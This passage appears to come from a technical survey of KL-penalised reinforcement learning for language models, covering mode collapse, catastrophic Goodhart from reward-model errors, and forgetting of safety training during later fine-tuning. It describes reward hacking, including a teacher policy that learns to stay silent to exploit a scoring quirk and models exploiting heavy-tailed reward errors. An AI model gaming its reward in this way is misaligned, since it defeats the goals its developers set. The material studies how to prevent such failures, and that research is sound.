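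*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other f-divergences as a way to prevent lost variety. At the optimum, the reward r(y) equals βf'(Q(y)/P(y)) plus a constant, where f is the convex function that defines the divergence. Two answers with the same reward must therefore have the same ratio of new to old probability, Q(y)/P(y). A different f can help with unequal rewards and may improve training, but it can't make a rare correct answer as likely as an equally rewarded common one.

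### When training narrows the choice further

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. With rewards of 1 and 0, the exact optimum raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so pass@k rises for every k. If training lowers pass@k, the target did not cause the drop.

In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) start from reports that reinforcement learning reliably raises pass@1 without a comparable gain in pass@k. They attribute this largely to the KL penalty, and cite a theorem that a trained model cannot give a correct answer with noticeable frequency unless the reference model already did. The theorem depends on limited sampling, because training can't reinforce an answer that is never sampled. Exact tilting is not limited by sampling. If 1% of the reference model's attempts are correct, it can make each correct answer up to a hundred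 times as probable.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment also points to a problem in training. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave one point for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model preferred. Since the rewards were equal, the exact optimum keeps the original odds between the two numbers in every run, so it can't explain why some runs produced only 1s and others only 2s.

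An explanation comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a model with one free score per answer. Gradient ascent on average reward changes ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), the log odds of answer i against answer j, at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is the answer's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more probable one gains faster. Applied to the problem with two methods, the equation gives these results:

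| Stage | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0% | 3.0% | 67% |
| Gradient ascent, wrong answers down to 10% | 87.8% | 2.2% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent, wrong answers down to 1% | 98.2% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Exact projection, wrong answers at 1% | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1% |

Gradient ascent removes three quarters of the rare method's probability, although that method always earns full reward.

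Sinha and colleagues' equation covers average reward alone, so it doesn't support their claim that this collapse is inevitable even with a KL penalty. With a penalty and one free score per answer, the tilted target is the only point where gradient ascent can stop while every answer is still possible. But the gradient on a rare answer's score is proportional to the answer's current probability, so recovery can be very slow, as it was for refusals in Che and colleagues' analysis. The penalty also provides little incentive to recover. At β = 0.05, a model that always used the common method would score only 0.005 points less than one that kept both methods in their original proportions.

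Accuracy can also drop later in training. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In all five set-ups, accuracy on a mathematics test improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. The exact optimum never has a lower average reward than the reference model on the training prompts, so tilting alone doesn't predict such a drop.

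Huang and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to concentration on a single strategy, which they define as a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that no fixed penalty can prevent this concentration when the best strategy's lead in reward is large enough relative to β. For example, raising a strategy's probability from 10% to 99% multiplies its odds by 891. A lead of 0.34 points over all the others is enough to do this at β = 0.05, and 0.007 points is enough at β = 0.001.

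The size of the lead depends on what the network can learn. Suppose two equally common methods succeed in 95% and 90% of attempts. If the model can learn which attempts will succeed, the exact optimum removes the failures within each method, and the odds between the methods change by a factor of only 1.06. If it can choose a method but can't improve its execution, the change in odds depends on the average rewards of 0.95 and 0.90. The factor is then 2.7 at β = 0.05 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.001. Some loss of variety may therefore come from the network's inability to separate good attempts from bad ones, even if the optimiser finds the best solution the network can learn.

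### The case that a KL penalty preserves variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It derives the tilted optimum, observes that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the model can't collapse to a deterministic distribution. This is strictly true, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

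*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) offers a stronger argument, for models that learn without an answer key. The reward goes to whichever final answer is most common among the model's own attempts, so a model could get the full reward by giving the same answer regardless of its reasoning. The paper's method excludes the answer's tokens from both the reward and the penalty, so training acts only on the reasoning. A model could still make its answers agree by making its reasoning uniform, but the paper proves that the KL divergence this requires grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

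The proof assumes that uniform reasoning departs from the reference model by at least a fixed amount at a constant fraction of positions. This is plausible if the reasoning stays strange throughout, but it fails if one strange step makes the rest easy to predict. The penalty can also be weak even for a long text, since at β = 0.001 a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.1 points.

### Remedies that choose a broader target

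GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), applies to answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model, z, and replaces the reward of each good answer y with

r(z) + β ln [P(z)/P(y)].

P(y) cancels in the tilted optimum, so all good answers become equally probable. The adjustment can be small. At β = 0.05, an answer one-tenth as probable as z needs only 0.12 extra points of reward.

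With MARA, many runs of the number experiment produced 1s and 2s almost equally often. The evidence from open-ended writing is weaker. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt before training and 3.96 after GRPO, so there was little lost variety to restore. MARA raised the average to 4.14 with the usual divergence and 4.62 with the reversed one. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the smaller gain is indistinguishable from noise. A separate measure, based on differences in meaning, stayed below the untrained model's level under every method.

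Giving every rewarded text equal probability can also be a bad target. If a reward checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, pages of gibberish followed by the right number count as correct. There are far more such texts than sensible solutions, so MARA's exact optimum would put almost all its probability on gibberish. Real training avoids this only because the model hardly ever samples those texts. Ordinary tilting preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among equally rewarded texts, which keeps sensible solutions more likely than gibberish but also keeps rare good answers less likely than common ones.

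Lee and colleagues multiply the reference model by a guide function q before measuring the divergence. The optimum is then proportional to q(y)P(y)exp(r(y)/β), as if β ln q(y) had been added to the reward. Their q depends on how surprising a token is or how uncertain the model is about the next one, not on whether the answer is correct. With GRPO, the version based on uncertainty had the best average pass@1 and pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems. However, uncertainty is an imprecise signal, because Lee and colleagues find that it also rises where the model is merely restating the problem.

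Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current group of samples. The average of r/p under the model p is the sum of all rewards, which doesn't depend on the model, so the method works only because each update treats the frequency as fixed. The update is then the gradient of Σ r(y) ln p(y), which makes the method supervised training towards a target proportional to reward, an M-projection. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO converged to one region, while the new method found all four.

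*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea. It adds a term to GRPO that matches the model's relative probabilities within each group of samples to exp(r/α), for a chosen constant α. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, the average quality of solutions rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal baseline for text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% for visual ones. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to replacing a mode-seeking divergence with a mass-covering one, although the loss they minimise is a squared error rather than a KL divergence. Their added target also leaves out the reference model, so equally rewarded answers should become equally probable after an adjustment for length, and that change alone could explain the gain.

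Huang and colleagues control the mix of strategies directly. A second model lists several ways to solve each training problem, GRPO trains on attempts that use each of them, and an extra term stops any one strategy from growing much faster than the rest. Accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points above the baselines for Qwen models and up to 11.5 points above them for Phi, without the late drop. The method requires a person or model that can name the strategies in advance.

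### When no closest distribution exists

So far the optimum has existed, even if it was narrow. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, worked out when an I-projection onto a convex set exists. According to *Copula-based Estimation of Continuous Sources for a Class of Constrained Rate-Distortion-Functions* (2024), there is exactly one I-projection if the set of allowed distributions is convex, closed in total variation, and contains at least one member at a finite KL divergence from the old distribution. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

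The distributions with a required average reward always form a convex set, because mixing two distributions with the same average leaves that average unchanged. The set is also closed if rewards have upper and lower limits, but it may not be otherwise.

In a Pareto distribution where the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more, the average reward is 2. A designer who wants an average of about 22 can pick a high threshold t, raise the chance of exceeding it to 10/t, and keep the relative probabilities of rewards on each side of t the same. Rewards above t average 2t, so this adds about 20 to the overall average.

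| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance after | Added to the average | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 million | 20.0 | 0.000002 |

Raising the threshold always lowers the divergence, but only the old distribution has zero divergence, and its average is 2, so there is no minimum. The distributions in the table approach the old distribution in total variation, but their averages don't approach 2, so the allowed set isn't closed. Tilting also fails because, for any positive λ, exp(λt) eventually grows faster than the tail shrinks, which makes the constant Z infinite.

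Csiszar later defined a generalised I-projection, the limit that distributions satisfying the constraint approach as their divergence from the old distribution falls towards its lower bound. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) notes that this limit need not satisfy the constraint itself. In the Pareto example, the limit is the old distribution.

The projection can also fail to exist with much lighter tails. Suppose rewards t > 1 have density proportional to exp(−t)/t³, which gives an average of 1.35. Tilting can raise the average to at most 2, because the exponentials cancel at λ = 1 and Z is infinite for any larger λ. The best way to reach a higher average is to add a tiny chance of an extreme reward to the λ = 1 distribution. There is still no minimum, but each extra point of average reward now adds about one nat of KL divergence, so large gains are no longer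 possible with almost no divergence.

A language model with a maximum text length can produce only finitely many texts, so an I-projection exists for every average it can reach. But the danger remains in practice if a few very improbable texts have enormous rewards.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to errors in a reward model, writing the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the error. Developers use the KL penalty partly to limit the harm from X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

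A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−at). Theorem 1 generalises the Pareto example to all heavy-tailed distributions with a finite average. It shows that a new distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. Theorem 2 shows that with light tails, limiting the divergence also limits the average, and the average returns to its original value as the divergence approaches zero.

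Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. The proof multiplies the probability of every text with a reward above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another, which is Jeffrey's rule with two cells. It then derives the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution over texts. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, average reward can grow without limit while average value stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

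By Theorem 4, if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimum's average value grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence matters because it makes exp(U/β) the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so tilting acts on value and error separately. Suppose V and X are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 4. At β = 1 the optimum is 2.5 nats from the reference model, and average reward rises by 5 points, 1 of them from value and 4 from error, so the model still improves. The theorem requires tails lighter than every exponential. If the chance of a reward above t falls like exp(−t), no optimum exists for β of 1 or less.

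Kwa and colleagues consider independence unrealistic and give an example of what can happen without it. In their example, V has a standard normal distribution. The reward is exact for texts with V above 1 or below −1, while those in between have a normal error with variance 4. As the reward threshold rises, the selected texts come mostly from the middle group, where large positive errors produce high rewards but V can't exceed 1. The average value of the selected texts approaches 1, not 0 as the paper says, because better texts within the group need smaller errors to reach the threshold. Even if the tails were light, dependence of this kind could explain why earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell under heavy optimisation.

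Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the reward distributions of two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's rewards for random tokens and Starling's rewards for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. These samples are too small to show much about events with a probability of one in a trillion, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

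The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by 0.026 points, at a divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. Writing only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary texts would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

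This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in Starling, although a better search might find worse sequences. It doesn't show that every KL penalty is large enough. At β = 0.001, a model that wrote only this sequence would lose 1.34 points to the penalty and gain 2.6 in reward, so it would still score higher than the reference model. Developers may be protected at such settings because training never samples a text with a probability of exp(−1,340).

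### Staying close to an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reference model only imitates people, so a model that stays close to it may not stay close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and an imitator that can't rule it out gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. D(person||imitator) is 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent. A trained model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but D(model||person) is infinite.

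Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that people will maximise the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the second kind of hypothesis at least about a millionth of the total weight. A trained model can then maximise reward after the event with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the paper proves that this improvement is extremely slow.

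They tested part of this reasoning on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy wrote the student's side of a conversation, and they used reinforcement learning to train a policy for the teacher's side. The teacher earned up to one point for each student reply, depending on how positive it sounded, and half a point for an empty reply. They designed the policy so that it could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

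With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little to the KL divergence. The student soon fell silent too, and the empty replies brought a steady reward. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those from the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons, and to those from the 10-nat policy in 85%.

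The proof in *Don't Peek at the Answer* does not cover this case, because the departure from the reference model happens once rather than throughout the text. A budget of 20 nats averages only about 0.08 nats per token of conversation, and the average is smaller in longer conversations even though the teacher is just as silent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence. To estimate how far the teacher had moved from real people, they note that a limit of 10 nats would correspond to behaviour found in about 1 of every 22,000 human conversations, and they doubt that teachers ignore their students even that often.

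The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change completely within a modest KL budget. The theorem also requires maximising reward to be a simple behaviour, which the experiment does not test. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence earned a high reward because of a quirk in the scoring.

### Limiting the reward or the divergence

Bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a divergence of D nats can't raise the average by more than the square root of D/2. The 0.00015 nats that added 20 points in the Pareto example could then add at most 0.009. But the designer has to bound each text's reward, not the average. Kwa and colleagues argue that if a bounded function is applied to the average, a model can come close to the maximum without becoming more useful. Capping individual rewards also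 gives all the best answers the same reward, so small differences in score no longer eliminate good alternatives.

A cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose reward would no longer depend on how large its biggest gains and losses were. Bounds also don't prevent behaviour like the silent teacher's, since the reward for each reply in that experiment was already between 0 and 1.

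Replacing the KL divergence with another measure can help or hurt. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even when the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Raising the probability of a disastrous action to 1% changes total variation by 0.01, whether the action started at one in a trillion or at zero. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats if it started at one in a trillion and infinite if it started at zero.

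Chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL. It limits the rise in average reward to the square root of the product of the divergence and the reward's variance, even for heavy tails, provided the variance is finite. With a Pareto tail of 1/t³, for instance, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows the average to rise by at most 0.87, while any KL limit above zero allows it to rise without bound. But a chi-squared limit also makes desirable changes difficult. Taking a useful behaviour from 1 in 10,000 texts to half of them requires a KL divergence of 3.9 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500.

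Changing the divergence doesn't correct a reference model that gives too much probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. If three plausible models put an action at 1%, 0.5% and zero, the pessimistic probability is zero. The probabilities can then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If the plausible models include the true one, D(model||person) can't exceed D(model||pessimistic imitator), so a limit on the second also limits the first. Nobody can compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on approximations, such as a small collection of networks, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

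## Fine-tuning in stages: order and forgetting

Developers usually train a model in several stages, each starting from the previous stage's model. Under minimum-KL updating, a later stage can partly undo an earlier one, and the result can depend on their order. Trained networks also lose abilities that the exact minimum-KL update would preserve, such as answering prompts that the new stage never used.

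### Two requirements in either order

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are long with a safety warning, 10% are short with a warning, 10% are long without one, and 40% are short without one. The developer wants 90% of answers to include a warning and only 30% to be long. Jeffrey's rule applies to each requirement on its own.

| Requirement applied | Warning and long | Warning only | Long only | Neither | All warnings | All long |
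|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Warnings at 90% | 72.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Then long answers at 30% | 29.2% | 48.5% | 0.8% | 21.5% | 77.7% | 30.0% |
| Long answers at 30% | 24.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Then warnings at 90% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 57.8% |
| Both at once | 29.7% | 60.3% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 90.0% | 30.0% |

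The requirement trained last is met exactly, but the other no longer is. Training for length last leaves 30% of answers long and 78% with warnings, while training for warnings last leaves 58% long and 90% with warnings. This happens because the two traits are correlated, so shortening the answers also removes warnings.

Alternating between the two steps repairs the damage. If each round starts with the warnings step, the share of warnings after successive full rounds is 77.7%, 89.4% and 89.98%. Let R be the distribution that meets both requirements. Each step is an I-projection onto a set that contains R, so by the Pythagorean identity, it reduces the divergence of R from the current distribution by exactly the divergence of the new distribution from the previous one. This remaining divergence starts at 0.85 nats and can't fall below zero, so the steps must shrink towards zero and the process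 converges.

The limit meets both requirements and is also the minimum-KL solution. The odds of a long answer start 16 times as high with a warning as without one, and neither step changes that ratio. Only one distribution has this ratio and both required totals. Statisticians call the procedure iterative proportional fitting.

### The dispute over Jeffrey's rule

When a person's beliefs depend on the order in which she received the evidence, that looks like a fault. The philosopher Frank Döring gave the example of an investigator who tries to find where an explosion started in an aeroplane by looking at which rows of seats are still intact. The order in which she notices the rows shouldn't affect her conclusion.

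According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, the usual reply came from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who made the point to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A new probability of 0.9 reflects everything the believer knows, including what she knew before the latest observation, so if she makes the same observations in a different order, she has no reason to arrive at 0.9 at the same step. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved that two updates to fixed probabilities commute only if neither update alone would change the probabilities that the other sets. In the example, raising warnings to 90% moves long answers from 50% to 74%, so the condition fails.

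Hartry Field proposed in 1978 that an observation should instead fix the factor by which the odds change. Updates by fixed factors always commute, because multiplication does. In Daniel Osherson's example, a glimpse of a patch of sky raises someone's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.7, which multiplies the odds by 7/3. If a weather report had first lowered the probability to 0.3, the same factor would bring it back to 0.5. The sky would have to look more like rain to raise it to 0.7.

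Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by using ratios of probabilities instead of odds. Wagner shows that this can fail, because a ratio that works with one set of starting probabilities may be impossible with another. In Jeffrey's own worked example, once Wagner corrects the arithmetic, the probabilities halfway through add up to 441/437, which is more than 1. Jeffrey later found a remedy but never published it.

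Field's proposal also has difficulties. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated glances at the same thing would drive a probability to certainty. Wagner answers that a person learns nothing new from a second glance, so its factor is 1. His answer separates what someone learns from what they see, and Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, uses another of Döring's examples to question it. Two people glimpse a bluish-green shirt under neon light. One had been almost sure it was blue and becomes less sure, while the other had thought blue very unlikely and now thinks it more likely. Their odds move in opposite directions, so by Field's standard they learned different things from the same glimpse.

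Marc Lange defends Jeffrey's rule by arguing that in the troublesome cases, changing the order changes the experiences themselves. For Lange, a child who has spilled paint and sees a parent scowl and then laugh has different evidence from one who sees the parent laugh and then scowl. Petersen finds this too simple, since one sequence could be a film of the other played backwards. He suspects that order matters only sometimes. That seems right for evidence, and Carnap's point already removes the charge that the rule itself is inconsistent.

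The order of fine-tuning stages matters when a stage fixes a final probability, as when a developer trains until 90% of answers have warnings. If a stage instead uses a fixed reward r and KL penalty weight β, its exact optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and then renormalizes. Two such stages therefore give the same result in either order, provided the second uses the first's output as its reference model.

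In the example, the first order in the table multiplies the odds of a warning by 9 and the odds of a long answer by 0.15. Applying the same factors in reverse order first lowers the share of long answers to 13%, then raises it to 30% as warnings become more common. Warnings again end at 78%. The order no longer affects the final result, but the second stage still cancels part of the first stage's effect.

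In staged fine-tuning, the effect Garber objected to becomes a prediction. Repeating a requirement of 90% warnings changes nothing, but repeating the same reward with a reset reference model raises the warning rate from 90% to 98.8% and then to 99.9%. Two stages at β have the same optimum as one stage at β/2.

### Keeping the earlier requirement

A reviewer asked Khalifa and colleagues whether a designer can add a constraint without starting again. They answered with a result from Csiszár. Let C be the set of distributions that satisfy the first constraint, and C' the subset that also satisfies the second. Projecting the original model onto C and then projecting the result onto C' gives the same distribution as projecting the original model directly onto C'.

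For the proof, call the original model P, its projection onto C p, and the projection of p onto C' r. Take any distribution c in C'. Three uses of the Pythagorean identity give

D(c||P) = D(c||p) + D(p||P)

D(r||P) = D(r||p) + D(p||P)

D(c||p) = D(c||r) + D(r||p).

By the third line, D(c||p) ≥ D(r||p). The first two lines then imply that D(c||P) ≥ D(r||P), so nothing in C' is closer to P than r is. In the example, the stage for warnings takes 0.37 nats and the stage for both requirements takes another 0.48, for a total of 0.85, the same as the direct projection.

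The λs from the first stage are useful as starting values for the final set, but they don't stay the same, although Khalifa and colleagues say they can be reused directly. The λ for warnings rises from 2.20 after the first stage to 3.21 once the length limit is in place, because shorter answers need a stronger push to keep their warnings.

The theorem covers only exact projections. A trained network approximates p, and its errors carry over into the next stage. Khalifa and colleagues expect the first network to be a better starting point than the original model, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

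In practice, a new stage usually drops the old requirement and takes the latest model as its reference. The two choices have different effects:

| Requirements in the second stage | Reference model | Warnings | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Original | 38% | 30% |
| Length only | First-stage model | 78% | 30% |
| Length and warnings | Original | 90% | 30% |
| Length and warnings | First-stage model | 90% | 30% |

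Resetting the reference model preserves most of the earlier gain. If the penalty still measured distance from the original model, the first stage would have no effect on the optimum, and warnings would be rarer than before any training. Warnings still fall from 90% to 78% because the second stage drops the first stage's requirement.

### Later training and lost safety

The table applies when both stages use the same prompts. Safety training often uses harmful requests, while a later stage might use only mathematics problems. In that case, minimum-KL updating for each prompt separately would leave the answers to harmful requests unchanged, as with the survey personas. Any decline in safety must therefore come from the network's shared weights.

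In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can make an aligned model less safe even when the people doing it don't intend that. Researchers later looked for the seemingly harmless examples that cause this. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes two safety tests in its measurements of what models forget.

They trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, a set of math problems and the two safety sets. Supervised training used correct answers from a larger Llama model. Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the gain on the training task and the average drop on the other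 tests, in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Gain, supervised | Drop, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
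| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The drops are averages, so they don't show how much of the loss was in safety. But the training method made a large difference. In four of the six cases, GRPO caused almost no forgetting while improving performance on the training task about as much or more.

Some of this forgetting may be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. On AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, supervised training on Countdown cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to zero, while GRPO left it at 42.0%. A model could keep all its knowledge of the world and still score zero if it treated every prompt as a puzzle. Chen, Razin and colleagues cite supporting evidence that a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt can bring forgotten behaviour back.

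### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation based on KL divergence in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, on picking up a can. They measured the language model's forgetting on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model's on opening and closing drawers. The reinforcement learning used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty.

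With any method, a model forgets less if it is trained less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised training caused much more forgetting at the same level of new skill, most of all in mathematics. On the chemistry task, supervised training produced the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

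To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a test small enough to run hundreds of times. They first trained a three-layer network on pictures of digits and pictures of clothes. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled with any even digit. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothes. The table shows how well each quantity predicted forgetting, given as the share of variation explained by a quadratic fit. All distances between output distributions are measured on the digits, the new task.

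| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| D(reference\|\|model) | 0.96 |
| D(model\|\|reference) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, best of two measures | 0.55 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training fell on the same curve. In the language-model experiments, D(reference||model) still explained 71% of the variation.

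Two perfectly accurate solutions can differ widely in their KL divergence from the original network. Suppose that, for an even digit, the network gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 18% and each of the five wrong ones 2%. Conditioning on a correct label raises each correct one to 20%, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. One of the supervised runs instead taught the network to label every even digit 0, which requires a divergence of 1.71 nats.

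The researchers also used supervised learning to train a network on labels drawn from the closest perfect solution. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the target matters more than the algorithm. Their appendix defines the closest solution by D(reference||solution). That divergence is infinite here, as in Judy's limiting case, but conditioning is the natural answer with either order of the arguments.

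### Why reinforcement learning might stay close

On-policy training means training on answers the current model has just written. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this training keeps a model near its starting point even without a penalty. Keeping only the correct answers from a sample gives the I-projection onto perfect accuracy, as with the filter for curses. Fitting the model to those answers is an M-projection. By their theorem, repeating the two steps leads to the perfectly accurate model in the family that is closest to the reference, measured by D(model||reference).

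The theorem assumes that each fit is exact or that the errors have a finite sum. It also requires a model family with a special geometry that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. The condition on errors is too weak, because an imperfect fit can change the odds between two correct answers and later exact steps preserve those odds, so even one error can change the end point.

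Ordinary gradient ascent constantly makes such errors, which is how it nearly eliminated the rare solution method in the earlier example. But this loss of variety adds little to the KL divergence. When wrong answers are down to 1%, the exact projection is 1.05 nats from the reference model and gradient ascent's result is 1.11. A model that had learned only the rare method from a teacher would be 3.42 nats away. Reinforcement learning can therefore keep a model close to the reference in KL divergence and still reduce the variety of its answers.

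Shenfeld and colleagues tested the role of on-policy data by comparing four methods on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers both caused little forgetting. Supervised training and SimPO, which also uses wrong answers but takes its examples from outside the model, caused more. In this comparison, forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own answers, which contradicts a rival proposal by Song Lai and colleagues that learning from mistakes protects old abilities.

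### Rival accounts of the cause

Chen, Razin and colleagues agree that on-policy data is the key to reducing forgetting, but they doubt that KL divergence explains forgetting. Across 18 runs with their two smaller models, the correlation between D(reference||model) and the drop on other tasks was 0.52. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between GRPO, which had low divergence and small drops, and the other methods. Without the six GRPO runs, the correlation in their published figures is 0.37. In four of the six comparisons between two supervised runs on the same task and model, the run with the larger divergence forgot less. They estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise may explain some of the mismatch between divergence and forgetting.

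One of their baselines, Self-SFT, directly tests the projection argument. The original model wrote five answers to each training prompt, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. Those answers are samples from the I-projection, like the labels that worked so well on the digits. Yet after Self-SFT on MMLU, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on the other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when a larger model supplied the answers.

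This is probably because training on a fixed set of samples moved the network far past its target, which was close to the reference model. After Self-SFT, the reference model's divergence from the trained one was about 39 nats per answer, against 4 nats after GRPO. Removing most wrong answers should require far less divergence than 39 nats, unless nearly all the original answers were wrong. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned the new task less well, even with more passes through the data.

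When Chen, Razin and colleagues had the current model write new training answers at the start of each pass, supervised training matched or beat the usual version on the new task, and the model forgot little or nothing. Having the right target evidently isn't enough if the network can't learn it accurately from old samples.

They explain the benefit of on-policy data with a simulation that represents an old and a new skill as bell curves. Supervised training minimises D(target||model), and reinforcement learning minimises D(model||target). When the model was a single curve, supervised training lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old skill and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the model had a separate curve for each skill, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost none, because reinforcement learning moved the curve for the new skill and left the other in place.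 When the new skill was far enough from the old one, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

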